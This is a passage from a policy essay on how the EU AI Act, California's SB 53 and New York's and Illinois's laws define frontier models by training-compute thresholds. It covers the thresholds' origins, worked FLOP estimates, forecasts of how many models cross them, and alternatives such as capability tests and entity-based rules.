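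This answers the charge of exclusion better than the charge of dominance. National bodies cast the votes, and a consumer group with one expert can't follow five working groups as closely as a company that employs several. The Commission's final assessment is a check, as the rejected cybersecurity draft showed. But the Commission accepts that it may not interfere in technical content that satisfies the law, and where the law requires only that systems be "sufficiently transparent", quite different standards could satisfy it.

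On 27 November 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Her recommendations aren't binding. If the Commission eventually cites the standard on transparency, the nurse's lawyer should be able to obtain the text under the 2024 ruling, but may still be unable to find out who proposed its wording or which company employed them.

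## Frontier models and thresholds of training compute

American law defines "frontier model" much more precisely than "transparency", a word that doesn't tell a company exactly what it has to do. Three states define a frontier model by a single number, 10^26 operations, which a company can compare with its own training plans. The number dates from 2023, and models have changed a great deal since then. People have never agreed on what makes a model "frontier".

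### What "frontier" meant

The Stanford researchers' term "foundation model" implied nothing about danger. The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act applied it to models trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The final Act dropped the term, but California's law uses almost the same three phrases, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Cavello and colleagues call this kind of exchange between the EU and the United States "cross-pollination".

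The term "frontier AI" originally referred to models that could be dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, helped to popularise it. The paper used the term for highly capable foundation models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping someone design a chemical weapon. Nobody can test a model for such abilities before it exists, so an appendix suggested training compute as a simple substitute and gave 10^26 FLOP as an example.

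The word also acquired a comparative meaning. Later that month four AI companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, which defined frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. The British government, preparing for its AI Safety Summit in November, also counted models that match the most advanced. *Data on AI Models* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, instead defines a frontier model as one that was among the top ten in training compute when it was released.

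These definitions diverge as models age. OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly at the frontier in 2023 and is now far behind it, but it still has whatever dangerous abilities it had then.

### How the laws word it

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well at tasks that posed serious security risks, such as enabling powerful cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. Companies had to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of safety tests.

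In practice, the interim compute figures decided who had to report. The order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. As the Center for Data Innovation points out, no model on the market had reached 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, so the figure applied only to future models.

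| Law or draft | Term | Test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Dual-use foundation model | High performance at tasks posing serious security risks; interim reporting above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; or a Commission decision | In force |
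| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier model | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Frontier model | AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million; or a model distilled from one, at a cost above $5 million | Replaced |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Frontier model | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
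| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Frontier model | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier model | As in California | House discussion draft |

The EU AI Act treats training compute only as evidence of a model's capabilities, and the legal test is the comparison with the most advanced models in Article 3(64). A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can therefore argue that the model is an exception. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, shows that the amendment of the Act that month kept this test.

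California's SB 53 defines a "frontier" model by its compute and addresses danger separately, by requiring the developer to consider whether the model poses a "catastrophic risk". This means roughly that the model could contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. In one of the findings that AGORA reproduces, the legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law.

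SB 53 also blurs the distinction between a model and a system. It defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs, which is close to the OECD's definition of an AI system. A developer could therefore dispute whether operations used for the software around a model count towards the 10^26 threshold.

New York briefly had a more elaborate definition. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required companies to calculate the compute cost of the final training run from average published cloud prices. It also covered distillation, in which a developer uses a large model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment replacing it on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.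 The original act was to take effect after 90 days, so its distillation rule can't have been in force for much more than a week.

The replacement, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. It also changed the test for a large developer, which was originally spending more than $100 million on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state now uses California's figure of $500 million in annual revenue.

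Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would have required large developers to pay for an audit every year from 2028. If the shared definition comes to cover harmless models, the mistake will therefore cost companies more in Illinois than in California.

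The House draft and a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 use the same threshold. The senators' bill applies to "advanced" AI systems above 10^26 operations. Whether or not Biden's officials took the figure from Anderljung's appendix, it has since spread largely by copying. The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for it.

These laws omit the order's lower threshold for biological models. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in February 2025, took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train, which is 20 times the order's threshold for such models but only a fiftieth of the three states' threshold.

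### One model under several laws

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13). The rule of thumb gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. That is well over the EU's threshold but only 38% of California's, which is 10^26. To reach California's threshold with a model of about the same size, Meta would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

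Now assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year, as developers find better methods and data. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated roughly this rate for language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Meanwhile, the largest training runs have been growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts that trend at 4.6-fold a year. Starting from 10^26 in both cases:

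| Years later | Compute needed for the same capability | Compute of the largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^27 |

After three years, a developer could match the original model with 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold. The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 5 to 14 months for each halving of the required compute, which would put the three-year figure between about 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

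The two columns show why "update the threshold" is ambiguous. A legislature worried about a particular ability, such as helping with biological weapons, would have to lower the threshold each year, because training a model with that ability takes less and less compute, while one that wants to cover only the most advanced models would have to raise it. After three years the two thresholds would differ by a factor of about 2,600. The French and German governments took the second position when they asked the Commission for a higher figure, and much of the literature on outdated thresholds also takes it without discussing the first.

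The cost floor that New York originally included, and later dropped, was the only part of its definition that would have adjusted to the price of computing. As prices fell, it would have automatically raised the amount of compute needed for the law to apply. If a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second costs $2.50 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $170 million, which is above the floor. If the price per operation halved, the same run would cost about $87 million and the law would no longer cover the model.

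The American laws count "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act counts only floating-point operations, so training that used integer arithmetic might fall outside the wording of the EU's presumption. None of these laws adjusts for precision, so an operation on 4-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers, although the 4-bit operation takes far less hardware.

### The Commission's guidelines of July 2025

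The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its generality and the range of tasks it can perform, without a numerical threshold. The Commission added a compute threshold in non-binding guidelines in July 2025. Under these guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A draft from that spring had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP.

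The 10^23 FLOP criterion is only indicative. The guidelines give the example of a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which doesn't count because its range of tasks is too narrow. A model below the threshold can still count if it is unusually general. The threshold is low by current standards, since a model with a billion parameters would reach it after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that such a training run costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

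Training compute doesn't reliably indicate how general a model is, because a developer can use any amount of it to train a program that only plays chess. This is presumably why the guidelines also include a criterion based on what a model produces.

The guidelines also treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model in the example above, the modification would have to exceed 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission accepted that few modifications would meet this test at first.

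Under the one-third rule, a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own customer letters can be sure it hasn't become a provider. But a small modification can matter a great deal. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Doing the same to a much more capable open model would take far less than a third of the compute used to train it.

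California is even more lenient with companies that modify models. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's total training compute, but a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. A company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model therefore doesn't become a frontier developer unless its own compute meets the threshold.

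### How many models are over the line

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It counted about two more a month during 2024. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 such models, plus 22 that it thought were probably below the threshold but couldn't rule out. It doesn't seem to have published a newer count, and second-hand figures for 2026 conflict.

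Epoch AI rated only nine of these 33 estimates as high-precision. Where developers had disclosed too little, it often inferred training compute from benchmark scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the model met California's definition.

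The 33 models came from 12 companies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, assumes that only about 5 to 15 providers will have systemic-risk duties. Twelve is within that range, even before excluding companies that don't sell in the EU. But one of the 12 was the Saudi oil company Aramco, whose Metabrain model was trained with an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and was never among the most advanced.

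The first model above 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. That May, Epoch AI projected how many would follow:

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

The conservative scenario assumes that investment levels off once companies finish the clusters they were already building. All three scenarios count only notable models with their own training run, so Epoch AI treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share one large training run, as a single model. A regulator that counted every version would get a higher total. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 foundation models will exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. This forecast isn't fully independent of Epoch AI's work, because its main source is Epoch AI's database.

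Both forecasts are more than a year old, and the spending they assume may not continue. But even the conservative scenario has dozens of models above 10^26 by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with a definition meant for a few exceptional ones.

### Why compute predicts less than it did

Over-inclusion would be tolerable if the threshold at least caught every dangerous model. Several changes in how developers build models make that less likely.

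Better training produces a more capable model from the same compute. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B, released seven months earlier. By the rule of thumb, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and training Llama about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much.

Distillation transfers abilities from a large model to a small one. Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The model then generates 5 trillion tokens of text, on which the company trains a second model with 20 billion parameters. Training the second model takes only 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but generating the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act's recitals count the generation of synthetic data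 as training, so the small model's total is 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, and the small model would be far below 10^26 FLOP even if a court counted the compute used to generate the text.

New York's original law would probably not have covered this model either. At the prices assumed earlier, the small model's training run would cost about $1 million, a fifth of the law's minimum for distilled models.

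Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable with relatively little compute. The developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions, and adjusts it towards the attempts that succeed. DeepSeek used this method to turn V3 into R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and coding tests in January 2025. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and the formula counts only those in use. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and reinforcement learning added little to that. R1 was below the EU's threshold, while Epoch AI believed that o1 was above it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel cited DeepSeek when it questioned whether the Commission would keep FLOP as its principal measure.

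Models like o1 and R1 also do better when they spend longer on a problem, but none of the thresholds counts computation at the time of use. A model that uses 400 billion parameters performs about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it generates. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000, it uses 100 times as much computation and may solve problems it would otherwise fail to solve, but its legal status is the same. Because longer reasoning can raise benchmark scores, Epoch AI stopped using those scores to infer the training compute of such models.

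Training compute is still relevant, because the richest developers also use all these methods on their largest models. A model with very high compute is therefore still likely to be among the most capable, but there is now less reason to assume that a model with modest compute is safe to ignore.

### Compute as a cheap first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these limits. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, 2024) recommends compute only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler don't think compute alone should determine what precautions a developer must take.

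Training compute is a practical measure for setting legal thresholds. Developers can estimate it before training at almost no cost. It is also hard to fake on a large scale, because large training runs need chips and electricity that leave records. And since compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts nearly every university and small company.

A filter also saves officials' time. Stan reported in July that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. That is too few to test each of the hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP, but plausibly enough to examine a few dozen.

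This defence is convincing for a law in which crossing the threshold leads to a closer look, but it fits the existing laws less well. In the EU, a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP takes on the full systemic-risk duties unless it persuades the Commission otherwise. California's law is closer to Heim and Koessler's advice. Its heavier duties depend on revenue, so a smaller company with a frontier model must mainly publish basic facts about it, avoid misleading statements about risk and report serious incidents.

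A compute threshold also needs to be paired with a way to catch dangerous models that fall below it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate such models. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models, but extending its coverage to those models would require a new law.

### Alternatives to a fixed number

Capability tests would directly measure the abilities that legislators fear. Biden's order defined its models by capability, and Trump's order of June 2026 relies on a classified test of cyber capabilities. But such tests can be run only after training, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. Models do better with more time to reason, better tools and better prompts, so a law would also have to specify how much of each to allow. A developer that wants to avoid regulation has little reason to get the best performance from its model.

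Company size is much easier to check. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for covering companies according to measures such as their spending on AI research and development. It argues that much of the risk comes from how a company works, including how it uses models internally, and that a rule about companies still applies when training methods change. The three states do this in part with their $500 million revenue test. But a revenue test can cover the wrong companies. A start-up that had raised billions but sold nothing yet would escape the strictest duties, while a large retailer that trained one unremarkable model above 10^26 operations would face them.

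A relative rule, such as one covering the ten models trained with the most compute, would never need updating. Epoch AI's median scenario has about 11 new models in 2030 that use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, compared with more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP in total, so a regulator's workload would stay manageable. But a company would need its rivals' compute figures, which most keep secret, to know whether its model was covered. A model could also leave the category because competitors had trained bigger ones, even though it was no safer than before.

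That is acceptable if society adapts to each generation of models, for example by repairing the software flaws those models can find. A repost of the European Commission's questions and answers gives such adaptation as one reason the set of systemic-risk models may change. This assumption is safer for hacking, where defenders can use the same models, than for biological weapons.

### Designation by capability in the EU

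The Commission can already consider criteria other than compute when it designates a model. According to the text on Hannes Snellman's site, it may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the dataset, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

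No designation of a model below 10^25 FLOP seems to have become public by early December 2026. The scientific panel is still new, and held its second regular meeting, its first in person, on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The lack of decisions doesn't show that no model warrants designation. A model such as R1 would have been an obvious candidate in early 2025, when it rivalled one of the leading American models, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models only began to apply in August 2025.

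The two routes also differ in who must supply the evidence. A provider whose model is above the threshold must prove that the model is an exception, while officials must gather the evidence on a model below it. The developer of that model may have had no duty to test for systemic risks.

### Evidence that could decide the dispute

A fairly simple study could test the factual part of the disagreement. CAISI or a similar institute could take models from across the range of training compute and test them on the same dangerous tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, with the same tools and the same amount of reasoning. If nearly all the models that succeeded were above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be a sound filter even if many harmless models were above it too. If models well below 10^25 FLOP regularly succeeded, the threshold would fail as a filter, which is the only purpose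 its defenders claim for it. Repeating the test each year would show how fast the compute needed for these tasks was falling, which is now extrapolated from general benchmarks.

Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold or they know that it will. The Commission could add to the evidence by publishing how many notifications it has received, how many providers claimed that their models were exceptions, and how many of those claims succeeded. If many succeeded, that would suggest that 10^25 is too low to identify the most advanced models. If the Commission often designated models trained with less compute than the threshold, that would suggest that compute is the wrong measure, because no single figure could then both exclude models like Aramco's and include models like R1.

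Legislators could not determine from either source whether "frontier" should mean the most advanced models or the dangerous ones. Until they choose, the same test results could justify raising or lowering the threshold.
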